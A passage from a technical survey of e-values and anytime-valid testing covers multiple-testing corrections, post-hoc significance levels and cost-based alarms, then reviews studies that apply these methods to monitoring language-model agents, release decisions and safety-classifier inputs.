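The extra flag depends on the e-values of the six unflagged versions. If each of these had fallen to 0.5, the average would be 2.14, and closed e-BH would flag only three versions. The e-values of healthy versions usually fall towards zero in a long run, and the fourth version would then need an e-value of 17.5, which is still less than the 25 that e-BH requires.

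Closed e-BH never flags fewer versions than e-BH, and it can flag some when e-BH flags none. For example, if two versions have e-values of 15 and 5, e-BH flags neither and closed e-BH flags both. The operators may also choose among the permitted sets after seeing the data. They could report only the versions with 60 and 55, but not the version with 60 alone, because its e-value and the six e-values of 1 average only 9.4. With ten versions there are 1,023 groups to check, but faster algorithms avoid checking every one. Ramdas and Wang include the method in their book.

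The same principle improves methods based on p-values. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) derives a closed version of BH, which needs positive dependence or a somewhat weaker condition. The next table counts rejections at α = 0.05 on four datasets common in this literature. "Corrected BH" is the version valid under any dependence.

| Hypotheses | BH | Closed BH | Corrected BH | Closed corrected BH |
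|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 4,289 | 767 | 801 | 129 | 145 |
| 4,919 | 1,340 | 1,412 | 614 | 677 |
| 7,128 | 1,249 | 1,275 | 617 | 648 |

The correction eliminates between 45% and 83% of the rejections, and closure recovers only a small part of them. Operators who plan to look at the data only once and have good reason to assume positive dependence therefore gain much more from that assumption than from closure.

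Randomization can further increase the number of flags. One method divides all e-values by the same random number between 0 and 1 before it applies e-BH. Bai and Ramdas (2026) improved on this in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. In nearly all their simulations, a randomized form of closed e-BH was the most powerful of eight methods. But with randomization, two teams could get different results from the same data, as with random tie-breaking.

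### When new versions keep arriving

To use e-BH, the company must know the number of hypotheses in advance. If it releases an eleventh version, every threshold rises by 10%, and existing flags may disappear. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) solves this by replacing 1/K with a fixed weight for each hypothesis. The weights add up to at most 1 over the infinite series of hypotheses. A version can belong to a set of j flags if its e-value is at least 1/(α × its weight × j). The proof for e-BH still holds with these weights.

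Later versions need larger e-values because the series is unlimited. With weights of 1/(i(i + 1)), the twentieth version has a weight of 1/420. At α = 0.1, it needs an e-value of 1,400 to be one of three flagged versions, while the first version needs only 6.7. Weights that decrease more slowly would lower the e-values needed for later versions but raise them for earlier ones.

Fischer and colleagues' procedure can flag a version long after its release, once later flags have lowered that version's threshold. An older method, e-LOND, decides on each hypothesis when it arrives and never revisits the decision. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) uses closure to strengthen e-LOND. The strengthened method's computing time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses.

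In a deployed system, new versions arrive while labels for the old ones are still coming in. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) extends closure to this case, where both the list of hypotheses and the evidence about each keep growing.

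## Can the tolerated error rate or the response be chosen after seeing the evidence?

An e-process lets operators choose when to stop, but every alarm threshold so far came from a level they fixed beforehand. They may prefer to choose the level after seeing the evidence. After three days, the classifier's running product was 30.5, and the operators might want to announce a rejection at level 1/30.5, or about 0.033, instead of 0.05. If they had stopped after the first day, when the product was 9.2, they might have settled for a rejection at 0.11. Unlike ordinary p-values, e-values allow both choices, although the guarantee then holds only on average.

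### A level chosen from the data

A test at a fixed level α is valid if its false-rejection probability divided by α is at most 1. If the level depends on the data, the false-rejection probability given the chosen level, divided by that level, can differ between levels. The post-hoc guarantee is that the expected value of this ratio under the null is at most 1. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, calls the ratio the "size distortion", because statisticians call a test's false-rejection probability its size.

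Suppose an analyst claims significance at the 0.01 level if p is at most 0.01, and otherwise tests at the 0.05 level. If the null is true and p is uniform, the analyst rejects at 0.01 with probability 0.01 and at 0.05 with probability 0.04. The expected ratio of false rejections to the level claimed is 0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 = 1.8. Ramdas and Wang point to the common habit in the social sciences of marking p-values with asterisks after computing them. With one asterisk for 0.05, two for 0.01 and three for 0.001, the expected ratio is 2.7.

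In the extreme case, the analyst uses the p-value itself as the level and therefore always rejects. The ratio is then 1/p, whose average under the null is infinite if p is uniform.

An e-value E avoids this problem if the operators reject at their chosen level only when E is at least 1/level. The ratio is then 1/level after a rejection and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds E, however they chose the level. Under the null hypothesis, E has an expected value of at most 1, so the ratio does too.

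Koning also proves the converse, that only reciprocals of e-values have this property. The expected ratio is largest when the chosen level is always the smallest one at which the test rejects, which is the p-value. This largest expected ratio is the expected value of 1/p, and it is at most 1 exactly when 1/p is an e-value. Koning calls such a p a post-hoc p-value. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it can usefully exceed 1. For example, an e-value of 0.5 corresponds to a post-hoc p-value of 2.

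In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) study tests whose level can depend on the data only in certain ways. They show that a test that no other test improves on must still be based on e-values. If the level is fixed, their result reduces to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful ordinary test.

The operators can choose both the stopping time and the level, because an e-process is an e-value at every stopping time. But they must take the level from the e-process's value when they stop, not from its highest value so far, because that maximum is not an e-value.

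### Responses with different costs

Operators usually have more options than raising an alarm or not. Suppose that when the classifier is healthy, doing nothing wastes no money, labelling extra messages wastes 5 units, sending doubtful messages to staff wastes 10, and withdrawing the classifier wastes 100. The operators are willing to accept an average waste of one unit.

After seeing an e-value e, the monitoring team chooses the response with the largest loss in a false alarm, as long as that loss is at most e. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of e is at most 1, so the expected loss from a false alarm is also at most 1.

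The matching p-value rule withdraws the classifier if p is at most 0.01, involves staff if p is at most 0.1, and labels more messages if p is at most 0.2. With only one of these responses available, the expected waste would be exactly 1, for instance 0.01 × 100. With all three, it is

0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 2.4.

The next table applies both rules to one day's 50 messages, using the earlier factors of 2 and 8/9.

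| Errors | e-value | Response by e-value | p-value | Response by p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 | none | 0.122 | label more |
| 9 | 4.1 | none | 0.058 | involve staff |
| 10 | 9.2 | label more | 0.025 | involve staff |
| 11 | 20.7 | involve staff | 0.009 | withdraw |
| 12 | 46.6 | involve staff | 0.003 | withdraw |
| 13 | 104.9 | withdraw | 0.001 | withdraw |

At an error rate of 10%, the p-value rule wastes 1.74 units on average. This is less than 2.4 because error counts are whole numbers, but still over the budget. The e-value rule wastes only 0.26, so it is more cautious than necessary.

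Operators who know the three costs in advance can repair the p-value rule by dividing its cutoffs by 2.4. They would then label more messages after nine errors and withdraw the classifier after twelve, sooner than with the e-value rule. The repaired rule is also an e-value rule, because the waste from its response has an expected value of at most 1. Ramdas and Wang prove that any rule that keeps the expected cost within a budget amounts to comparing costs with some e-value.

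The repair fails if the options change after the data arrive. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a scientist expects to choose between vaccinating nobody and vaccinating the people at highest risk. The results are unexpectedly strong, so the second option becomes vaccinating everyone, which makes the loss from a mistake ten times as large. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) shows that e-values, unlike p-values, still control the expected loss when the whole decision problem, including its losses, depends on the data. The classifier's operators could therefore consider a fourth response that nobody had thought of before the incident, as long as its loss is at most e.

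The limit applies to one response per e-value. Operators who respond repeatedly can keep the total within the budget by subtracting the cost of each response from the skeptic's wealth. After the first day, they have 9.2 and spend 5 on extra labels, which leaves 4.2. The next two days multiply this by 0.81 and 4.1, giving about 13.9, which is enough to involve staff at a cost of 10. The remaining wealth plus everything spent is a test supermartingale, so the expected total waste is still at most 1.

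The guarantee does not limit the harm from keeping a faulty classifier. An operator who never responds satisfies it, so operators also need an e-value that grows quickly when the error rate is too high.

A response can also grow continuously with the evidence. Ramdas and Wang imagine a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs 10 million dollars, and approval, which requires p ≤ 0.05, would bring in a billion. The useless drug has a 5% chance of approval, so the company expects 50 million in revenue and 40 million in profit, and it runs the trial. If the regulator instead caps the company's revenue at 10 million times an e-value, the expected revenue from a useless drug is no more than the cost of the trial.

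### Prediction sets of a fixed size

A doctor may have time to consider only three possible diagnoses, but an ordinary prediction set, built for an error rate fixed in advance, can contain any number. Gauthier and colleagues instead let the user fix the largest acceptable size, then compute the smallest error rate at which the set stays within it.

For the customer message scored by its odds, the soft-rank e-values were 0.72 for billing, 1.65 for cancellation and 7.90 for technical. A two-label set has to exclude "technical", which requires a tolerated error rate of at least 1/7.90, or about 0.13. A set with only "billing" also has to exclude "cancellation", which raises the minimum to about 0.61. The operators can see from these rates that a two-label set is reasonable but a one-label set is not.

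Gauthier and colleagues tested this on the 62 classes of FEMNIST, using a network with 87.6% accuracy. In each of 100 runs, they drew 2,000 calibration images and one test image, then looked for the smallest level between 0.01 and 0.30 that gave a set of at most three labels, or at most five. In one example, a set of five labels had a level of 0.07.

The exact post-hoc guarantee bounds the ratio between the probability that a set misses the true label, given the reported level, and that level. On average, this ratio is at most 1. Gauthier and colleagues also give a simpler statement, that the sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 minus the average level. They derive it by replacing the average of the ratio with the ratio of the averages. This approximation is good if the level hardly varies, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the reported level is 0.02 for half of the inputs,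 whose sets always contain the true label, and 0.30 for the other half, whose sets miss it 60% of the time. The average ratio is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, so the exact guarantee holds. The average level is 0.16, so the simpler statement implies that at most 16% of the sets miss the true label, but 30% do.

In the experiment, the simpler statement held for both set sizes. But the measured coverage is imprecise because each run used only one test image. If the true coverage were 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage would be about 2 percentage points.

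Operators can put an exact limit on the overall probability of a miss by capping the level. If they never accept a level above 0.30, each miss contributes at least 1/0.30 to the average ratio, so that probability is at most 0.30. The example above reaches this limit.

### A tolerance for incorrect language-model answers

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, González and colleagues, 2025) applies post-hoc levels to answers from language models. If a model answers a mathematical problem in five steps and makes its first mistake in the third, the partial answers that stop after the first or second step are correct, and all longer ones are incorrect. The method gives each partial answer an e-score, the reciprocal of an e-value for the null hypothesis "this answer is incorrect". A low e-score is therefore evidence that the answer is correct.

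The calculation has four steps:

1. A separate model estimates how likely each partial answer is to be correct. A function such as the odds turns this estimate into a value that is larger for more promising answers.
2. For each calibration problem, whose answers people or another model have already checked, take the highest value among the *incorrect* partial answers, or 0 if there are none.
3. Compute the soft-rank e-value of each new partial answer by comparing its value with these highest values.
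4. Report the reciprocal. The user keeps all answers whose e-score is at most the chosen tolerance.

Suppose there are 99 calibration problems, and the highest odds for an incorrect answer to each problem average 0.5. A new answer with an estimated 95% chance of being correct has odds of 19. Its e-value is 100 × 19/(19 + 49.5), or about 27.7, and its e-score is 0.036. An answer with an estimated 80% chance has an e-score of 0.13.

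Step 2 uses the highest value because keeping even one incorrect partial answer counts as an error. If the problems are exchangeable, the most convincing incorrect answer to the new problem has a valid e-value, and every other incorrect answer has a smaller one. The guarantee therefore holds even if the estimates in step 1 are poor. By default, Dhillon and colleagues average the e-values from three functions of the estimate.

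They tested two ways of choosing the tolerance afterwards. In one, the user sets a maximum, such as 0.1, and then lowers the tolerance to the highest score among the answers kept. In the other, the user keeps a fixed fraction of the partial answers and reports the highest score among them. They compared e-scores with p-scores, the corresponding conformal p-values, on two collections:

- ProcessBench contains mathematical problems with answers from 12 language models. Human experts marked the first incorrect step in each.
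- UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5. In one test, an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 4 for both following instructions and helpfulness. In another, it needed 5 for both truthfulness and honesty.

Dhillon and colleagues randomly split the data 100 times into equal halves for calibration and testing, and tried maximum tolerances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. On ProcessBench, they varied the fraction kept in the same way. The e-scores kept the average ratio of errors to tolerance at or below 1 throughout. With p-scores, this ratio exceeded 1 except when the user kept no answers, and the average error rate was higher than the average tolerance.

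E-scores retained fewer correct answers than p-scores when the tolerance could not exceed 1. When the user kept a fixed fraction of answers instead, the two separated correct from incorrect answers equally well. A more accurate estimator improved both scores. On UltraFeedback, the guarantee is about agreement with GPT-4's ratings, so any mistakes in those ratings carry over to the guarantee.

### An average over cases

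Markov's inequality guarantees that a healthy classifier leads to a rejection at level 0.033 or lower at most 3.3% of the time. A rejection at level 0.033 does not mean that the operators have a 3.3% chance of being wrong, because if they always reject at level 1/e, they reject every time, including when the classifier is healthy.

The average can also hide differences between cases. With e-scores, the ratio is 0 for every problem without an incorrect partial answer. If 90% of problems are like this, the ratio for the remaining 10% can average 10. A user who mainly asks hard questions could therefore see many more errors than the tolerances suggest.

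A guarantee that held separately for every level an analyst might choose would be stronger, but Koning shows that no test with this guarantee could reject at a level below 1. Suppose an analyst rejects only if p is at most 0.01 and then reports the level as 0.02, while reporting 0.01 in all other cases. Whenever the reported level is 0.02, the analyst has rejected, so the false-rejection probability given that level is 1, and the ratio of that probability to the level is 50. Yet the analyst is being cautious, because an ordinary test would let the analyst report the same rejections at level 0.01. The expected ratio over all cases is 0.5, which correctly reflects this caution.

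### What should count as valid?

Limiting the expected ratio is still a choice, and earlier work mostly defended it by its connection to e-values. In *Axioms for validity*, Koning derives it from three requirements:

- Validity depends only on how often a procedure reports each decision.
- At a fixed level α, validity means a false-rejection probability of at most α.
- If a lottery unrelated to the data picks the level, a choice among valid tests is valid and a choice among invalid tests is invalid.

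Koning proves that only the limit on the expected ratio satisfies all three. To see how they work together, suppose an analyst rejects at level 0.05 if p is at most 0.05, and at level 0.10 if p is between 0.05 and 0.10. Under the null, each kind of rejection has probability 0.05. A lottery between two tests can produce the same frequencies. With probability 2/3, it picks a test with a nominal level of 0.05 that falsely rejects 7.5% of the time, and with probability 1/3, it picks one with a nominal level of 0.10 that falsely rejects 15% of the time. Both tests are invalid, so the lottery is invalid, and so is the analyst's procedure, which has an expected ratio of 1.5.

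The guarantee for each level separately violates the first requirement, because one procedure can satisfy the guarantee while another that always reports the same decisions does not.

Koning also criticises the simpler statement from the fixed-size sets as a general definition of validity. For tests, it requires the probability of a false rejection to be at most the average level. An analyst can satisfy this by reporting a level of 0.05 after every rejection and close to 1 otherwise. The high levels raise the average enough to let the analyst falsely reject at "level 0.05" about 51% of the time. Gauthier and colleagues' method leaves less room for this because it sets the level before anyone knows the true label, but a high level for easy inputs can still offset frequent misses at a low level.

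This criticism also assumes that "no rejection" is the same decision whatever level is reported with it. If non-rejections at different levels count as different decisions, the average-level definition satisfies analogous requirements. Koning argues that the assumption is closer to the spirit of ordinary testing, because a level reported without a rejection should not be used to excuse false rejections elsewhere.

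Someone who does not accept the third requirement can also make graded decisions with p-values. Ordinary p-values violate that requirement, as the earlier example of a coin toss between two invalid p-values showed, but they support a different guarantee. In the monitor with three responses, the p-value rule wastes 100 units with probability at most 1%, 10 or more with probability at most 10%, and 5 or more with probability at most 20%. Operators who want to limit how often each kind of mistake happens can use that rule's cutoffs unchanged. Operators whose mistakes all count against one budget need the e-value rule or the stricter cutoffs.

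## How well do these methods work on language models and agents?

An agent built on a language model works in steps, such as searching, calling tools, writing code and revising its work. A second model or a program can score each step before there is a final answer. Operators can use these scores to stop a run that is going wrong, or to decide when an answer is good enough to release. Because they check the scores after every step and may act after any of them, the guarantee of an ordinary p-value doesn't hold. Conformal e-values are also hard to apply, because each step builds on the previous ones and the scores within a run are not exchangeable.

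### Stopping a run that is likely to fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that a run will end in a correct answer. It uses scores from a verifier, a model that judges the run after each step. A false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded. Unlike the e-scores described earlier, which are for finished answers, this test works during the run.

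After step t, the evidence is a likelihood ratio:

Mₜ = (probability of the first t scores in failing runs) / (probability of the same scores in successful runs).

It works like the factors 2 and 8/9 in the classifier example, but it treats the whole sequence of scores as one observation, so the scores may depend on each other in any way. If the probabilities were the true ones, Mₜ would be a test martingale under the null, and flagging a run when Mₜ reaches 1/α would falsely flag at most a fraction α of successful runs.

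Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method estimates the ratio from finished runs:

1. Collect runs from the deployment setting, with the verifier's scores and the outcome of each run.
2. For each step t, fit a logistic regression that predicts the chance f of success from the first t scores.
3. Compute (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of runs that succeed. By Bayes' rule, this equals Mₜ if f and π are correct.

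Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after the third step the regression gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The estimated ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6. At α = 0.1, the monitor would flag the run once its estimated chance of success fell to 13%.

The estimated ratio's average under the null can exceed 1, so the ratio is generally not an e-process and the threshold 1/α has no exact guarantee in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues offer a second threshold, which they recommend for most uses. They set aside some of the successful calibration runs, record the highest ratio each reached, and choose a threshold near the top of these values. If runs are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the false-alarm rate is at most α. With α = δ = 0.05, this requires at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee doesn't depend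 on e-values. The procedure would work for any statistic computed during a run, and using the likelihood ratio only makes the test more powerful.

Two of the six datasets contain mathematical problems, three contain questions, and one contains online chess games. Two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the answers, and people played the chess games. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. One baseline flags a run when the verifier's estimated chance of success falls below α. Another does the same after recalibrating the verifier so that, for example, about 30% of the runs it gives a 30% chance succeed.

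Even perfect calibration does not limit false alarms. In an example from the paper, a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. An operator who flags every run rated below 1% then flags about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-rated group is so large that it produces about half of all successes.

The next table shows results on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several searches, at α = 0.5.

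| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier | 61% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, calibrated threshold | 48% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold 1/α = 2 | 21% | 62% |

A level of 0.5 lets the monitor flag up to half of all successful runs, which few operators would accept. At stricter levels, both versions of the method also kept the false alarm rate below α on all the question and mathematics datasets. The threshold 1/α is especially conservative on short runs, because Ville's inequality also covers runs of unlimited length. With this threshold, the monitor flagged only 4.5% of successful runs at α = 0.5 on medical questions, where the average run had 2.4 steps.

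Long runs caused too many false alarms. In the chess test, the null hypothesis was that White would win, and the engine Stockfish scored the position after every move. At low α, the method used the threshold 1/α and flagged more of White's wins than it should have, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratio for long games. The method also sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit when it was calibrated on only 50 labelled runs, but a couple of hundred were enough to keep it within the limit.

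Stopping flagged runs saves computation but also loses some correct answers. On the MATH dataset, the full runs used 333,283 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) and solved 58% of the problems. Stopping flagged runs saved 19% of the tokens but lowered accuracy to 50%, a loss of 14% of the correct answers. At the same accuracy, the raw and recalibrated verifiers each saved less than 5% of the tokens.

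The false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that are flagged, also differs from the share of flags that are wrong. If 90% of runs succeed and a monitor flags 10% of the successful runs and 80% of the failing ones, more than half of its flags are wrong. Operators of a reliable agent therefore need a low α, but in long runs the threshold 1/α was least dependable when α was low.

### Releasing an answer after repeated attempts

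A coding system may write a program, test it and try again many times. If it releases the first program with a high score, a wrong program gets a new chance to look good at every attempt. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, use an e-process to decide when to release. Their null hypothesis is that the task is beyond the system, meaning that the system cannot produce a reliable solution to it. The method has five steps:

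1. Run the system on other tasks, and collect the scores of answers that a stricter check finds to be wrong.
2. Keep only the highest of these scores as a reference pool.
3. For each new answer, compute a p-value from the rank of its score in the pool.
4. Convert the p-value into an e-value, and multiply the running product by it.
5. Release the current answer when the product reaches 1/α.

Every p-value uses the same pool, and reusing calibration data normally makes a product of e-values invalid. Cho and Sun avoid this problem by assuming that, on an infeasible task, the next score is no more likely to exceed any given value than a random draw from the pool, whatever the pool and the earlier attempts were. Each p-value is then valid given the past, and the product is an e-process. The proof is sound, but the guarantee depends on this assumption in the way that other methods' guarantees depend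 on exchangeability.

The method was tested on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote ten programs for each task. A program's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and a program counted as correct if it passed 70 hidden tests. A task counted as infeasible if none of its ten programs was correct. The pool held the top 55% of the scores from wrong programs, 170 scores in total.

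| Release rule | Released on 30 infeasible tasks | Released on 148 feasible tasks | Wrong among the latter | Average step on feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74% | 0.9% | 7.2 |
| First p-value ≤ 0.20 | 6.7% | 99% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| First p-value ≤ 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Model is confident | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.9% | 2.5 |

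The rule that waits for a p-value of 0.10 never releases anything. The pool contains 24 wrong programs that passed every visible test, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. The e-process can still release a program because it accumulates moderate evidence over several attempts. Across all 178 tasks, the e-process at α = 0.10 released 114 programs, all correct. The p-value rule at 0.20 released 149, usually at the first or second attempt, and 6 of them were wrong.

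Seeing no false releases in 30 infeasible tasks is weak evidence for the guarantee. If the true false-release rate were 9.5%, there would still be none in 30 tasks about 5% of the time.

The assumption also failed badly on one of the infeasible tasks, which was about matching patterns in lists. All ten programs were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, giving a p-value of 0.216. If the assumption held, the probability of ten p-values this low in a row would be at most 2 in 10 million. This happened because the system kept making nearly the same mistake, and the e-process counted each repetition as new evidence.

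The evidence in this case grew by a factor of about 1.19 at every attempt. Cho and Sun count the case as a success because the evidence had reached only 5.5 when the ten attempts ran out, but it would have passed the release threshold of 10 at the fourteenth. A wrong program that passes all 30 visible tests multiplies the evidence by 1.56, so a system that wrote such a program six times in a row would release it at α = 0.10.

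Their check of the pool cannot detect this problem. They computed p-values for wrong programs on held-out tasks and measured how many were at most 0.2. With a pool of all failures, 42% were, which ruled that pool out. With the top 55%, 11% were. Because the check combines the attempts from all tasks, it tests whether small p-values are too common overall, but not whether one small p-value makes the next more likely.

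They also prove that if the distribution of each p-value, given the past, differs from a valid one by at most ε, the limit on false releases grows by a factor of at most (1 + Mε)ᵀ, where M is the largest possible e-value and T is the number of attempts. With M = 1.56, ε = 0.05 and T = 10, the limit rises from 10% to 21%. The result allows for slight dependence between attempts, but if a system repeats itself almost exactly, ε is close to 0.8 and the limit exceeds 1.

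Power also depends on the choice of test. With 10 visible tests instead of 30, the e-process released nothing at α = 0.10 within ten attempts.

### Releasing answers from a model that keeps changing

Khosravi and Huo (2026, *Conformal Selective Acting*) want to limit the share of *released* answers that fail a check. The limit should hold at every moment, even while the model changes, as it would if a hospital retrained a small medical model every week on its own data. The permission test of Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro limits errors only as a share of all inputs.

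The new method samples five answers to each question and uses their agreement as the confidence score. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, it runs an e-process against the null hypothesis that at least a share α of the answers released at that threshold fail. An answer that the threshold would withhold leaves the evidence unchanged. An answer that it would release changes the evidence as in the permission test. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, for example, the evidence is multiplied by 1.05 if the answer passes and by 0.55 if it fails. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose e-process has crossed its limit, and withholds every answer until there is one.

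Because there are 15 tests, each e-process has to reach 600 if δ, the parameter for the total error probability, is 0.05. The rule for choosing λ is also conservative, so at α = 0.1 a threshold with no failures needs about 520 answers to pass, compared with 61 under the largest valid bet. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the e-processes on calibration data before deployment.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of released answers, so the theorem doesn't promise a rate below α in the early rounds. It also requires three conditions:

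- The model and its scores in each round depend only on earlier rounds.
- Less confident answers fail more often.
- A threshold that is safe stays safe, or any increase in its failure rate stays within a budget that the operators declare.

The third condition reflects the familiar weakness of permissions under drift, and retraining can easily violate it. In one of the paper's experiments, a model answered 800 mathematical problems and was fine-tuned after every 100. The estimated safe threshold fell three times in eight rounds. Khosravi and Huo measure the accumulated drift as 0.40 and consider it small enough, because their theory needs only a bounded total. However, if the operators never restarted the e-processes, a drift budget of 0.40 would raise the limit from 40% to 80%, well above the model's actual failure rate of about 50% across all problems. Restarting the e-processes keeps the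 budget smaller, but after each restart the system needs about 100 to 400 rounds to regain its permissions.

In practice the method did much better than this bound. The first tests replayed recorded answers to eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. The failure rate among released answers did not exceed α in any of 480 streams. With another method, which adapts conformal prediction to changing data, the failure rate exceeded α in 142. With conformal risk control, an offline method, it never exceeded α, but the method released nothing in 26 of 48 settings. For the main comparison, Khosravi and Huo set α for each benchmark to the smallest value at which at least one offline method released something. At these values, between 5% and 25%, their method released 29% to 72% of the answers.

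The second set of experiments fine-tuned models between rounds, on five benchmarks with 10,300 questions in total. The method again had no violations in 100 streams, and it released at least half of the answers. But these streams are shuffled repetitions of five recorded ones, so they are not independent. Shuffling also mixes answers from before and after each update, which removes much of the drift that the method is supposed to withstand.

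The third set arranged the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. The method never exceeded α, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings. However, Khosravi and Huo write in their abstract that it kept releasing answers in every setting.

In all these tests, the method receives a verdict on every answer, including withheld ones. Checking an answer against the benchmark's key took 59 microseconds, while generating it took about 17 seconds. An operator with such a fast and reliable check could run it before release and withhold every answer that fails. The method is useful when the verdict comes too late for that, for instance from a human reviewer. The operator can then have a random share of the answers checked and weight the results, as in active labelling, but permissions take proportionally longer.

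### Detecting changes in the inputs of safety classifiers

Safety classifiers flag harmful prompts to a language model. Their operators rarely get labels quickly, so Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors only the classifiers' scores. The study covers 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. In each, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts, then 300 that reflected the change, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get round a model's safety training.

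The main detector measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores and that of a fixed reference (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). It is not an e-process, and Leong set its alarm threshold from 50 streams without a change, so it has no guarantee for streams of a different length. In 694 configurations (86.8%), the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching unchanged stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The delay depended strongly on the combination of classifier and change. For example, with Llama Guard 3, the average delay was 94 prompts for a switch to Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but 28 for a switch to prompts with an adversarial suffix.

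These figures do not show how well the detector finds a loss of accuracy. The prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm.

Leong also tested a conformal martingale. It compares each score with 500 fixed reference scores and bets with the function κ × p^(κ−1), where κ = 0.3. A new bet starts at every prompt, the latest 50 run at once, and the method raises an alarm when one of them reaches 50/α. It raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the main detector. It detected every change for two of the classifiers, but only 57% to 77% of the changes for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, whose scores vary more on harmless prompts.

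No proof guarantees the low false-alarm rate measured here, because all p-values share one reference set and the correction for 50 simultaneous bets covers only 50 prompts, while the streams were much longer. The test streams were also drawn at random from the same 500 reference scores, so the reference matched them perfectly, and reusing it is harmless only in that case. With new prompts from the same source, the reference would be slightly off, and betting on that difference could cause false alarms.

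An earlier version of the study reported that a different betting test beat the main detector when only a few prompts had changed. Leong withdrew this comparison. The betting test had received more reference data than the main detector, which explained its apparent advantage. The code also had a separate error that let the size of a bet depend on the observation it applied to.

After an alarm, the system reweighted the calibration examples to repair its prediction sets, much as WATCH does. This failed for three of the four classifiers. A model trained to tell old prompts from new ones separated them perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Compressing the classifier's internal representation of each prompt to 32 numbers helped with one kind of change, raising coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 20.5 for ShieldGemma.

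### Comparing ways of using a model

Operators also have to choose how to use a model, such as whether it should answer at once or generate several answers and pick one. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compares four such policies, counting only correct answers given before a deadline. Gao replays recorded answers to the same prompts and bets that one policy is better than another. The policy that looked best varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the threshold of 20, and the largest final e-value was 3.675.

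That comparison had 120 prompts, but the two policies had different results on only three of them. A bet that one policy is better can at most double the stake on each such prompt, so the e-value could not have exceeded 8 even with three wins out of three. Reaching 20 takes at least five such prompts. The problem was too little evidence rather than the conservatism of e-values, since a one-sided sign test would not have settled the question either. Its p-value for three wins out of three is 1/8.

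Four policies, four tasks and three deadlines give 72 pairwise comparisons. To limit the chance of any false rejection among them to 5%, Gao would need an e-value of 72 × 20 = 1,440, which requires at least 11 prompts on which one policy won. A ranking of the policies without a test would have shown a leader for every task and deadline.

### Proofs, replays and live traffic

The proved guarantees differ mainly in how easily a deployed system can violate their conditions. Sadhuka and colleagues' calibrated threshold requires only that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and operators can recalibrate it when the agent changes. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires that the model not get worse at its permitted thresholds, which operators can check only afterwards. Cho and Sun's condition fails as soon as a system repeats its mistakes.

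Most of the experiments used outputs of real models or, in chess, real games. Leong simulated some tests by resampling stored scores for the unchanged streams or drawing the changed scores from a normal distribution. Even when the outputs were real, the inputs were mostly benchmark questions and collected prompts, in an order the researchers chose. Most of the language models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

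None of the studies monitored a system while it served users. In their "live" experiments, Khosravi and Huo updated the model as it ran, but the questions came from benchmarks. Leong came closest, testing on 3,768 prompts meant to represent the mixed traffic of a deployed system. On these prompts, the main detector's false-alarm rate for the one classifier tested was 5.4 times as high as on the original prompts, until Leong reset the threshold using representative traffic.

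## What does validity at all times cost, and when is a p-value better?

On the first day of the running example, 10 errors in 50 messages were enough for an alarm based on the p-value, but the e-value needed 11. If the classifier's true error rate were 20%, the p-value would trigger the alarm that day with probability 56%, and the e-value with probability 42%. Ramdas and Wang warn against concluding that e-values are less powerful in general. Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null, so the comparison depends on where the p-value and the e-value come from:

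- If the p-value is the reciprocal of the e-value, both reject in exactly the same cases.
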